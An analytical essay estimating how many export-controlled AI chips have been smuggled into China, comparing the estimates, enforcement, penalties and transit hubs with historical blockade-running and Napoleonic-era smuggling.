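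The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI draws on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 percent. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for chips, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The two medians are almost identical, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it does affect the low end. In the rough calculation above, a detection rate of 80 percent would give about 190,000 H100-equivalents, 60 percent about 255,000, and 10 percent 1.5 million.

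Using one rate for every scheme is also a problem because investigators are probably more likely to find the large ones. A scheme that moves 80,000 chips involves more people, paperwork and electricity than one that moves 50. If investigators have already found most of the very large schemes, the hidden remainder is smaller than a rate borrowed from tax evasion suggests, but it could easily be larger if they have missed another scheme as large as the Supermicro one.

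The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, an approach Epoch AI takes from Grunewald and Fist. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the H20 ban was pushing buyers towards smugglers, it allows for dealers selling as much as Gate of the Era, a firm that reportedly sold almost $400 million worth in those months. It then scales up the total, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters can find. The resulting median is about 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

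Finally, Epoch AI averages the two sets of random results, giving more weight to diversion. The blend has a median of 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 even though the smaller estimate has more weight. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging pulls the median of the blend towards them.

Averaging also narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The added precision is only partly justified, because the same five alleged smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so a mistake about them would affect both estimates.

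According to Epoch AI's figures, China lawfully bought or made at home about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of computing power. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of the country's supply at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top. Even the top figure is a little lower than the share of the Confederacy's rifles that came through the blockade.

### Other estimates, including for 2026

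Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips covers 2024 alone. They model two ways of smuggling. In one, dealers buy modest quantities through shell companies. In the other, real cloud companies in Southeast Asia order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send on at least 40 percent of them. They give a 75 percent chance that only the dealers operated at large scale, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that the framework is wrong. They acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, so they may have underestimated its difficulties.

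ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes their 2024 figure and adds a simulation for 2025, with a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, so one indictment raised the estimate by 30 percent.

For 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that smuggled chips provide about 22 percent of Chinese AI companies' computing power and chips rented abroad another 24 percent. *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, relays these shares from the *Wall Street Journal*, along with the think tank's projection that China will have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If the 22 percent applies to that total, smuggled chips would account for about a million of them.

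| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent interval | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 | 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16 percent including rented chips, 25 percent without them |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third, without rented chips |
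| Institute for Progress, reported by 정 | To the end of 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents, if the share applies to that date | Not reported | 22 percent including rented chips, 29 percent without them |

With rented chips excluded from the total, the last three estimates are fairly close, between a quarter and a third. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk uses Grunewald and Fist's number for 2024, Epoch AI borrows their method for counting dealers, and Fist works at the Institute for Progress. The estimates also all rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations.

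Trade statistics offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average chip price in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. That is roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for those two years, and it covers only one route, so the two figures are at least compatible.

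*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher estimate, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that much power would run about a million H100s. If many of the chips are newer models, their combined computing power would equal that of more than a million H100s. The report also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics for 2026.

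Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence for smuggling is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. That gap is weak evidence on its own, because Chinese officials record where a server was made and Taiwanese officials record where it goes next, so an ordinary, legal server shipped through Malaysia would add to it. The prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the detailed data to subscribers, but these prices are hard to explain without smuggling.

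Comparing smuggling with the trade before the ban, as historians do for cotton, would be misleading for chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers lawfully acquired about 198,000 A100s in the two years before October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 smuggled chips. By the cotton measure, leakage is well over 100 percent. But world demand for AI chips grew enormously in between, whereas demand for cotton was about the same in 1864 as in 1860. Chip smuggling should instead be compared with what China would have bought in 2025 without controls, which nobody can observe.

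### How much officers stop

The detection rate in Epoch AI's model is the share of smuggled shipments that officers seize before delivery or investigators discover later. The interception rate includes only the seizures. Detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat smuggler once can expose years of earlier sales, so a 25 percent detection rate could occur even if customs officers stopped almost no shipments.

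In a Florida case reported by Fortune (2026), prosecutors say a fake estate agency in Tampa got 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other 50 H200s. Investigators detected all three attempts, but only the 400 A100s count as leakage because only they got through.

Malaysia announced two seizures in 2026. In June, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 server units worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars (about $13 million) that had been falsely declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, they stopped another shipment with a similar false description (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments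 were bound for other places in Asia.

The two together are worth about $25 million, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues find for the year. The comparison is crude, since officers elsewhere have presumably made other seizures and the $11 billion may include some lawful trade. But even ten times that rate would be far below what the Union navy achieved. About one run in six through its blockade ended with the loss of the ship.

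A blockade-runner who reached Wilmington usually faced no later penalty for the voyage and could sell the cargo openly. A chip smuggler with assets or staff in the United States can deliver every shipment and still face arrest two years later. Most of the risk in chip smuggling therefore seems to come after delivery, so seizure figures are a poor measure of the total risk.

### Chips in boxes and chips nobody uses

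Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys a server and leaves it in its box in a warehouse near Johor. Nothing has leaked, because the chips have not reached China. But an inspector who visits the company's data centres will not find them and may well list them as missing.

This resembles the dispute over Megaspeed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors could find only about 86,000 in late 2025. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

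If Nvidia is right, the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's table should be close to zero, which would lower the rough diversion estimate above from about 610,000 to about 430,000. Another allegation would raise the estimate. Grunewald relays a report in *The Information*, based on two people's accounts, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. That is more chips than Epoch AI's whole table contains, although no outsider knows how much the two overlap.

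A boxed chip can still be smuggled to China later, just as goods on Heligoland could be smuggled to Hamburg on the next dark night. It makes sense to count such chips separately, as stock at risk of smuggling, particularly when the owner has no obvious use for them. AI chips lose value quickly, so few honest companies would buy thousands and leave them in storage for long.

A smuggled server that reaches Shenzhen but is never switched on counts as leakage, because it reached a forbidden destination, but it adds nothing to what Chinese companies can compute. The same is true of dealers' stock until they sell it. Grunewald and Fist found online sellers whose claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. If even a fraction of those existed, many smuggled chips were sitting idle at the time.

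Other chips may break or perform badly. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. ChinaTalk's total also does not subtract chips that have burned out. All the estimates in H100-equivalents therefore give the most computing power that smuggled chips could provide. Chinese companies get less than this, by an amount nobody has measured.

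## The smuggler's price: markup, risk and penalty

A smuggler has to recover the cost of lost shipments from the price of those that get through. The markup, which is the price at the forbidden destination divided by the lawful price, therefore gives some idea of how much risk smugglers expect.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a dealer buys a batch of chips at the lawful price C and spends T more getting it to China, for example on repacking and a detour through another country. Officers seize the batch on the way with probability q. If they do, the dealer loses the chips and incurs a penalty F, which includes fines and the monetary value the dealer puts on prison time. If the batch arrives, the buyer pays the resale price P.

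The dealer spends C + T whatever happens, receives P with probability 1 − q and pays F with probability q. On average, the deal at least breaks even if

(1 − q)P ≥ C + T + qF

Rearranging this gives the highest risk of seizure at which the deal is still worth doing:

q = (P − C − T) / (P + F)

The condition is a simplification. Several middlemen may share P, so the one who carries the risk may receive only part of it. The condition also treats a certain million dollars as equal to an even chance of two million, though a cautious dealer would want more money to take the gamble and a reckless one might accept less. It ignores the cost of tying up money in stock that is losing value. F is also hard to estimate, because a company with no money may never pay its fine, while an engineer with a house and family in California has a lot to lose.

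The formula also assumes that smugglers are punished only when their goods are seized. Replacing qF with dF accounts for arrests after delivery. Here d is the total probability of punishment, whether or not the goods arrive.

### Paying for a blockade-runner

The same condition applies to the steamers that ran the Union blockade. The main penalty was the loss of the ship. An owner whose ship got through could use it again, so F is the ship's price and C + T is the cost of the cargo, coal and crew.

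If the Union navy catches a ship on one run in five, q is 0.2 and the ship makes (1 − q)/q = 4 successful runs on average before capture. That is two round trips, close to Wise's average of just over four runs. The expected loss on each run is a fifth of the ship's price.

John Wilkinson, a Confederate naval officer, gives figures for one ship in *The Narrative of a Blockade-Runner* (1877). The Confederates bought the steamer *Giraffe* for £32,000, or about $155,000, and renamed it the *Robert E. Lee*. Under Wilkinson it ran the blockade 21 times and carried out between 6,000 and 7,000 bales of cotton, worth about $2 million in gold. That is roughly 650 bales and $200,000 per outward run.

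At q = 0.2, the expected loss on the ship was $31,000 per run. The expected value of an outward cargo was 0.8 × $200,000, or $160,000, which left about $129,000 after the ship loss to pay for the cotton, coal and crew. Cotton was cheap in the South because so little could leave. Crews were expensive, and James McPherson writes in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988) that by 1864 captains received $5,000 or more in gold for a round trip. Even so, an owner who shipped cotton at those prices could make a large profit.

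Carrying someone else's cotton paid far less. In 1864 the Confederate government required private runners to give it half their cargo space, and paid about fivepence a pound to ship cotton out. At that rate, 650 bales of 450 pounds each would earn about $30,000. Multiplied by 0.8, this is $24,000, less than the expected loss of the ship, even before the cost of coal. Owners needed their own half of the hold, or a good inward cargo, to make the voyage worthwhile.

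The calculation is sensitive to q. At q = 0.5, Owsley's figure for 1865, the $200,000 cargo would leave only about $22,000 for everything except the ship. McPherson says owners could recover their investment in one or two round trips, so a ship of average luck at q = 0.2 lasted just about long enough to pay for itself. Owners made fortunes when their ships lasted longer than that. Thomas Taylor, who managed the *Banshee*'s voyages, reports in *Running the Blockade* (1896) that the ship returned 700 percent to its shareholders before the Union navy captured it.

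Chip smugglers rarely risk anything as valuable as a blockade runner's ship. If officials blacklist their company, they can register another for a few hundred dollars. The exception is a company that has spent years earning the trust of Nvidia or a server maker, because replacing it would be slow and expensive.

### Two chip deals

Epoch AI lists both a lawful price and a resale price for two deals in its table of alleged smuggling. In the larger one, a broker called Mike sold about 4,800 H100s, worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price, for $230 million. In the other, a trader named Leslie Zhou sold about 2,000 for $103 million, against a lawful price of roughly $50 million. The resale prices were about 1.28 and 2.06 times the lawful prices. Epoch AI also says resale prices in general could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

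The table below gives the break-even probability of seizure for each markup, assuming extra transport costs 5 percent of the lawful price. The last column adds a fine of twice the lawful price. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026).

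| Case | Markup | Break-even q with no penalty | Break-even q with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's deal | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Low end of the general range | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| High end of the general range | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Zhou's deal | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

These figures are ceilings on the risk that the sellers expected. A dealer would not have accepted a markup of 1.28 if he expected officers to seize half of all shipments, but he would have accepted it if he expected no seizures at all. The markup also has to cover middlemen's profits, the cost of capital and the fear of prison, which leaves less of it to cover seizures. The ceilings therefore do not measure how many shipments officers intercept.

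The break-even probabilities are shaky even as ceilings, because the difference between the two deals may be mostly an artefact of the lawful prices used. Mike's customer paid about $48,000 per chip and Zhou's about $51,500, but the lawful prices were $37,500 and $25,000. Perhaps the $37,500 includes the server around the chips and the $25,000 doesn't. If Zhou's chips also had a lawful price of $37,500, the markup would be 1.37 and the break-even probability about 0.24 rather than 0.49.

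Grunewald and Fist cite reports of smuggled chips selling for little more than legal ones, which would imply an even lower ceiling on losses. With a markup of 1.05, a dealer who paid 5 percent for transport would break even only if every shipment arrived.

Direct evidence on interception is patchy. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that American agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors say the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth, so the seizures were just under a third of the total, but agents had already found this network. The two Malaysian seizures of 2026 amounted to about a quarter of 1 percent of that year's suspicious trade. If the true figure for all shipments is closer to the Malaysian one, the risk of seizure explains very little of the price. At q = 0.01, with 5 percent for transport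 and no penalty, a smuggler would break even at a markup of 1.06. The rest of the markup would then be a reward for having scarce chips to sell, or for risking arrest later.

### Insurance against seizure

Under Napoleon's Continental System, Lloyd's of London came to offer insurance against seizure by French customs officers, according to Isegoria's *International trade simply wasn’t the zero-sum game that Napoleon assumed* (2025), a blog post of extracts from Andrew Roberts's biography of Napoleon. The insurance let merchants replace an uncertain loss with a fixed premium.

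An insurer who covers the full value of a cargo has to charge a premium of at least q, the probability of seizure, to avoid losing money. A premium of 10 percent therefore means that the insurer expects officers to seize fewer than one cargo in ten. Like the markup, the premium gives only an upper limit on q, because it includes the insurer's profit, but it is a better estimate. Coffee could become more expensive in Frankfurt because of a poor harvest or stricter customs officers, and you could not tell which from the price alone. The premium depended mainly on how strict the officers were. When it rose, insurers, who had money at stake and news from many ports, were expecting more seizures.

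In Heckscher's account of the Continental System, Napoleon used the price of smuggling to set a tariff. His Trianon tariff of August 1810 let in colonial goods such as sugar and coffee at duties of around half their value, close to what smuggling was thought to cost, so that the treasury would collect what merchants had been paying smugglers. If smuggling did add half to the price of a cargo, the markup was 1.5, and the break-even probability of seizure could not have been above a third even if boats, porters and bribes had been free.

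Prices also moved as the formula suggests. After Napoleon tightened the ban in late 1810, colonial goods piled up in London, where they were cheap, while buyers on the Continent paid far more. Nobody has published a comparable price series for smuggled chips, so it is too early to say whether their markup also follows enforcement.

Lloyd's had an advantage over anyone insuring smuggled chips in the United States, because running coffee past French customs broke no British law. An American court would not enforce a policy on a shipment that violated American export law. Smugglers of textile machinery faced the same difficulty but still bought insurance, presumably because insurers who wanted repeat business had reason to pay claims.

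### Prize money and salaries

The probability of seizure depends partly on how hard enforcement officers try. The Royal Navy paid its crews partly out of what they caught. Once a prize court had condemned a ship and its cargo, the captors sold them and shared the proceeds as prize money. From 1808 the captain received a quarter, a third of which went to the admiral in command, and the sailors below officer rank shared half. In the American Civil War, Union crews usually shared half the value of a captured blockade-runner, and the other half went to a naval pension fund.

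Because prize money rose with the value of the captured cargo, crews pursued the most profitable smuggling hardest. But it also led captains to prefer chasing rich merchantmen to blockading a port with no traffic, and gave them a reason to seize neutral ships on thin evidence. Prize courts could make captains pay damages for such seizures, which restrained them somewhat.

Customs officers on land had similar incentives. The American collectors who enforced Jefferson's embargo were entitled to a share of the fines and forfeitures in their districts. Congress abolished these shares in 1874, after merchants complained that officers were using minor paperwork mistakes to extort settlements.

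BIS agents earn salaries. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the bureau head's testimony to Congress, reports that the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. The budget is less than 5 percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. Kessler called the staff "overburdened" and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". For 2027, the administration has requested $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

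The unit has already grown. In June 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). But Congress does not always provide what the bureau asks for. BIS requested $303 million in total in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) and received $235 million for that year, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

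Officials now defend the enforcement budget with an argument an eighteenth-century admiral would have recognised, that enforcement brings in more money than it costs. Mondaq's *More guards no guides* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Congress that enforcement agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually". Figures for the 2025 fiscal year in the Free Press Journal fit the bottom of that range. The enforcement unit cost $87 million and produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. That is about 3.2 times its cost, and the agents keep none of it.

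Judging agents by the fines they bring in could distort their work, as prize money distorted the work of naval captains. The big payments come from established companies with offices, assets and reputations to protect. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, and the design software company Cadence paid $95 million. A shell company that bought 2,000 GPUs and then dissolved will never pay anything, although catching its owner might do more to keep chips out of China.

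The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would bring back a form of prize money by giving informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports. This may work better for chips than paying the officers, because warehouse staff and accountants know which servers have gone missing, information that the 25 officials overseas mostly lack.

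### Maximum terms and actual sentences

On paper, the penalties for smuggling chips are severe. Violating the Export Control Reform Act, the main American law on the subject, carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department. The department's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* states that Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in the Texas case, faced up to 10 years for smuggling and unlawful export.

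Actual sentences can be far shorter. In *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, Clough (2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced one conspirator to a year and a day that June. The extra day can shorten the time served, because federal prisoners serving more than a year can earn time off for good conduct. In an earlier case involving chips with military uses, a court imposed a 63-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*.

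Most of the large cases have not reached sentencing. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. In the Supermicro case, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, more than two years after some of the shipments. The company's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large in Taiwan. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a newer case in October, which has only reached indictment.

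### Certainty or severity

The formula partly answers whether governments should catch more smugglers or punish them harder. With a markup of 1.5, a fine of twice the lawful price and a 5 percent chance of seizure, doubling the chance of seizure costs the dealer another 17.5 percent of the lawful price on average, because each extra seizure means both a lost sale and a fine. Doubling the fine costs the dealer another 10 percent. For any positive values, a given percentage increase in the chance of seizure (q) reduces the dealer's expected profit more than the same percentage increase in the fine (F).

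That advantage disappears once the goods have arrived. The dealer has been paid by then, and the expected punishment is just dF, so doubling the probability of conviction has the same effect as doubling the sentence. Because officers seize few chips in transit, much of the contest between smugglers and enforcers is over dF.

Prison sentences show how far severity and certainty could each increase. Suppose a dealer buys $20 million worth of chips and sells them at Mike's markup of 1.28, for a profit of about $4.6 million after transport. Suppose the chance of prison is 25 percent, Epoch AI's median for detection. This is a high estimate, because many detected schemes never lead to a conviction. A sentence of a year and a day would then deter only a dealer who would pay more than $18 million to avoid it, while a 20-year sentence would deter anyone who valued freedom at more than about $900,000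 a year. Courts could therefore increase severity a great deal without any new law, but if the true chance of prison is 2 percent, there is even more room to increase certainty.

People do not weigh years in prison this neatly. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns street crime rather than international trade, and a broker who compares routes and prices may calculate more carefully than a burglar. Still, a prison sentence in 2027 for servers shipped in 2025 is a remote threat to someone who can make a few million dollars this month.

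Severe penalties often failed to stop smuggling in the age of sail. Roberts writes that smugglers of coffee and sugar under Napoleon risked branding and ten years' penal servitude, and that after 1808 repeat offenders occasionally faced death. Both goods still got through, and the trade shrank most when Napoleon had troops to spare for the coast. This suggests that the likelihood of being caught deterred smugglers more than the severity of the punishment, although he also increased some penalties in those years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

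Britain made smuggling a capital crime in 1736, but smugglers went on landing enormous quantities of tea until a tax cut ruined them. In 1784 the Commutation Act reduced the duty on tea from 119 percent to 12.5 percent, and lawful sales more than doubled within a couple of years. In the formula's terms, Parliament left q and F unchanged and brought P down towards C.

Something similar may have happened on a small scale in July 2025, when the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, though it is unclear whether it recovered after China imposed its own restrictions on the H20. American officials can't make much use of this method, because they would have to license so many of the best chips to bring their price in China down to the legal price that Chinese companies would get the computing power the controls are supposed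 to deny them.

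## Transit through third countries

A smuggler who cannot ship goods directly to a forbidden buyer can route them through a *transit hub*, a port or country outside the ban. The best hubs are close to the market and have enough lawful trade to hide the smuggled goods. It also helps if the local government, or whoever runs the port, profits from the traffic and has little reason to inspect it closely.

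### Sint Eustatius, Heligoland and Amelia Island

Sint Eustatius, a Dutch Caribbean island of about 21 square kilometres, was already a free port when the American colonies rebelled in 1775, and merchants of any nation could trade there almost untaxed. The Dutch Republic forbade arms exports to the rebels, but Amsterdam merchants sent gunpowder to the island anyway, some of it in tea chests, and American captains paid for it with tobacco and indigo. J. Franklin Jameson's *St. Eustatius in the American Revolution* (1903) reports that 3,182 ships left the island in thirteen months of 1778 and 1779, about eight a day. The governor, Johannes de Graaff, did little to stop the arms trade. After Britain protested, the Dutch authorities called him home to explain himself, then let him return to his post.

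Britain declared war on the Dutch Republic in December 1780, partly over the trade through St. Eustatius. Admiral George Rodney reached the island in early February 1781, before news of the war did, and took it almost without a fight. He seized about 130 merchant ships in the harbour, sent a squadron after a convoy of 30 that had just left, and kept the Dutch flag flying for weeks so that more would sail in. He valued the haul at more than £3 million.

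Much of the trade moved to St Thomas, a neutral Danish island about 225 kilometres away. The detour was short, so the closure cost merchants far more in lost stock than in longer voyages. The rebels also needed Sint Eustatius less by then, because France had joined the war as their ally in 1778 and could send them arms openly. French troops captured the island in November 1781, and the Dutch got it back in 1784. Its trade was flourishing again by 1790.

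The trade moved several times in northern Germany. French troops occupied Hanover in 1803, and Britain responded by blockading the Elbe and the Weser, so merchants supplied Hamburg through Tönning, a small port in neutral Danish territory. When Denmark sided with Napoleon in 1807, the Royal Navy took Heligoland from the Danes. British merchants filled the island with coffee, sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth, which small boats carried to the German coast at night. Heckscher reports that about 120 ships unloaded there between August and November 1808.

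Heligoland was an unusual hub because it belonged to Britain, the country whose goods Napoleon had banned. Merchants on the island could trade openly, and Napoleon had no fleet to take it. He closed the opposite shore instead, annexing Holland in July 1810 and the German coast as far as Lübeck that December. Some of the trade had already shifted to Gothenburg in Sweden and to the Baltic ports. After the Baltic confiscations of late 1810, merchants turned south. Thomas Tooke, a merchant and economist who lived through the period, describes in *A History of Prices* (1838) how sugar from London went by sea to Salonica and then on horseback through Serbia and Hungary to Vienna.

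The new routes were slow and expensive, and they replaced only part of the trade lost in northern Europe. Total British exports fell sharply in 1811, although the United States also shut out British goods that year.

Amelia Island, in Spanish Florida, lost its first use as a hub when the United States stopped banning trade with Britain. The island lies at the mouth of the St Marys River, then the border with Georgia. Jefferson's embargo let American ships sail between American ports, so captains loaded cotton, rice or flour for the little town of St Marys and crossed to the Spanish side, where British ships were waiting. After the embargo ended, Congress let the remaining ban on trade with Britain lapse in 1810, and cotton could again go straight from Savannah and Charleston.

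The island's smugglers still traded in enslaved people, whose import the United States had banned from the start of 1808. They landed captives on Amelia Island and took them across the river into Georgia. American troops occupied the island from 1812 to 1813 and took it permanently in December 1817. By then slave smugglers were also using Galveston, on the coast of Spanish Texas.

### The prediction and what would refute it

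The old cases suggest that closing one hub moves traffic to others and raises its cost. The displacement ratio, G/L, measures how much of the traffic moves. L is the annual value of restricted goods that stop passing through the closed hub, and G is the annual increase through all other hubs beyond what would have happened anyway. If the closed hub loses $1 billion of smuggled servers a year and other hubs gain $700 million as a result, the ratio is 0.7, and $300 million less reaches the buyers.

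The trade can reasonably be called displaced if half the traffic moves elsewhere within a year. The markup should rise to cover the higher cost, since a smuggler has to pay new middlemen and wait longer to be paid.

| Traffic through other hubs | Price at the destination | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces most of the loss | Rises | The prediction holds |
| Replaces most of the loss | Does not rise | The traffic moved, but at little cost |
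| Replaces little of the loss | Rises | The closure worked, and the prediction is wrong |
| Replaces little of the loss | Does not rise | Demand fell or buyers found another source, so the case is not a fair test |

The events of 1810 and 1811, however, suggest that the ratio should be lower when officials close several neighbouring hubs at once. When Britain closed Sint Eustatius, traders could still use St Thomas nearby. Napoleon shut most of a coastline within a few months, and the trade shrank because the nearest open routes were much worse.

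### The chip hubs

Companies in Singapore buy many Nvidia chips, but most of the chips go directly to data centres or warehouses in other countries. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but that only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary that year, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Most of these sales are presumably legitimate, which makes an illicit order easy to hide among them.

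Malaysia receives the machines themselves. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so a large order of servers for Johor looks normal. Juniewicz found a gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian trade records.

TechSpot reports that Chinese AI developers have also favoured Indonesia and Thailand for accessing Nvidia hardware, and billions of dollars have gone into Indonesian AI infrastructure. Indonesia was the other source of the suspiciously expensive servers that SemiAnalysis found in Chinese trade data.

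Taiwan makes most of the chips and assembles many of the servers, and smugglers may also use it as a route. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Server shipments from Taiwan to other Asian countries are routine. Taiwan has its own export controls, and in June 2025 it began requiring permits for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC.

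Smaller routes run through other countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that works from public records, found six shipments worth $642,060 and traced some of Vietnam's A100s to Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. These amounts are very small compared with the Malaysian gap, although Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. Still, smugglers who had to leave Malaysia would already have some routes elsewhere.

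Chips can also pass through one forbidden destination on the way to another. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of the companies says it got the chips from Malaysia. These are the sellers' own claims, and they may be offering hardware they don't have.

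### A first test: Singapore in 2025

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies over server purchases. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion that March, up 366 percent from a year earlier, according to the hardware news site 3DTested. In March 2023, they were $3.4 million.

This is weak evidence of displacement. One month is very little time to rebuild a smuggling route. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and buyers everywhere had reason to hurry because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May. Servers bought by Singapore companies may also always have gone directly to Malaysia, in which case a change of buyer would not affect the trade figures.

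Tom's Hardware reported that a Chinese AI company had been renting servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian data centre asked the client to register a company in Malaysia instead. The chips stayed where they were. This was a rental rather than smuggling, but a shell buyer could also switch countries by registering a new company, which costs much less than sending sugar over the Balkans on horseback did.

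### The November 2026 licence requirement

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security gives no country-by-country evidence for the diversion risk it sees. This makes it hard to assess the choice of Brazil, which is far from China and from the known smuggling routes.

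Buyers do not need the new licence if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. The exemption is based on the assumption that American companies are less likely to divert chips. That is probably true of the large cloud companies, but an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate, since the alleged front company in the Florida case was in Tampa.

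BIS can add countries to the list. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign companies and individuals who take part could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

Besides the list of five, the rule restores licence requirements for several existing groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster, so smugglers have fewer choices for a new hub. Vietnam has long belonged to one of those groups, so the route that Kondi found there is probably covered already. India and Taiwan are in none of them, which makes them two of the first places to look if the traffic moves. India also has a growing data centre industry in which a large order would not stand out.

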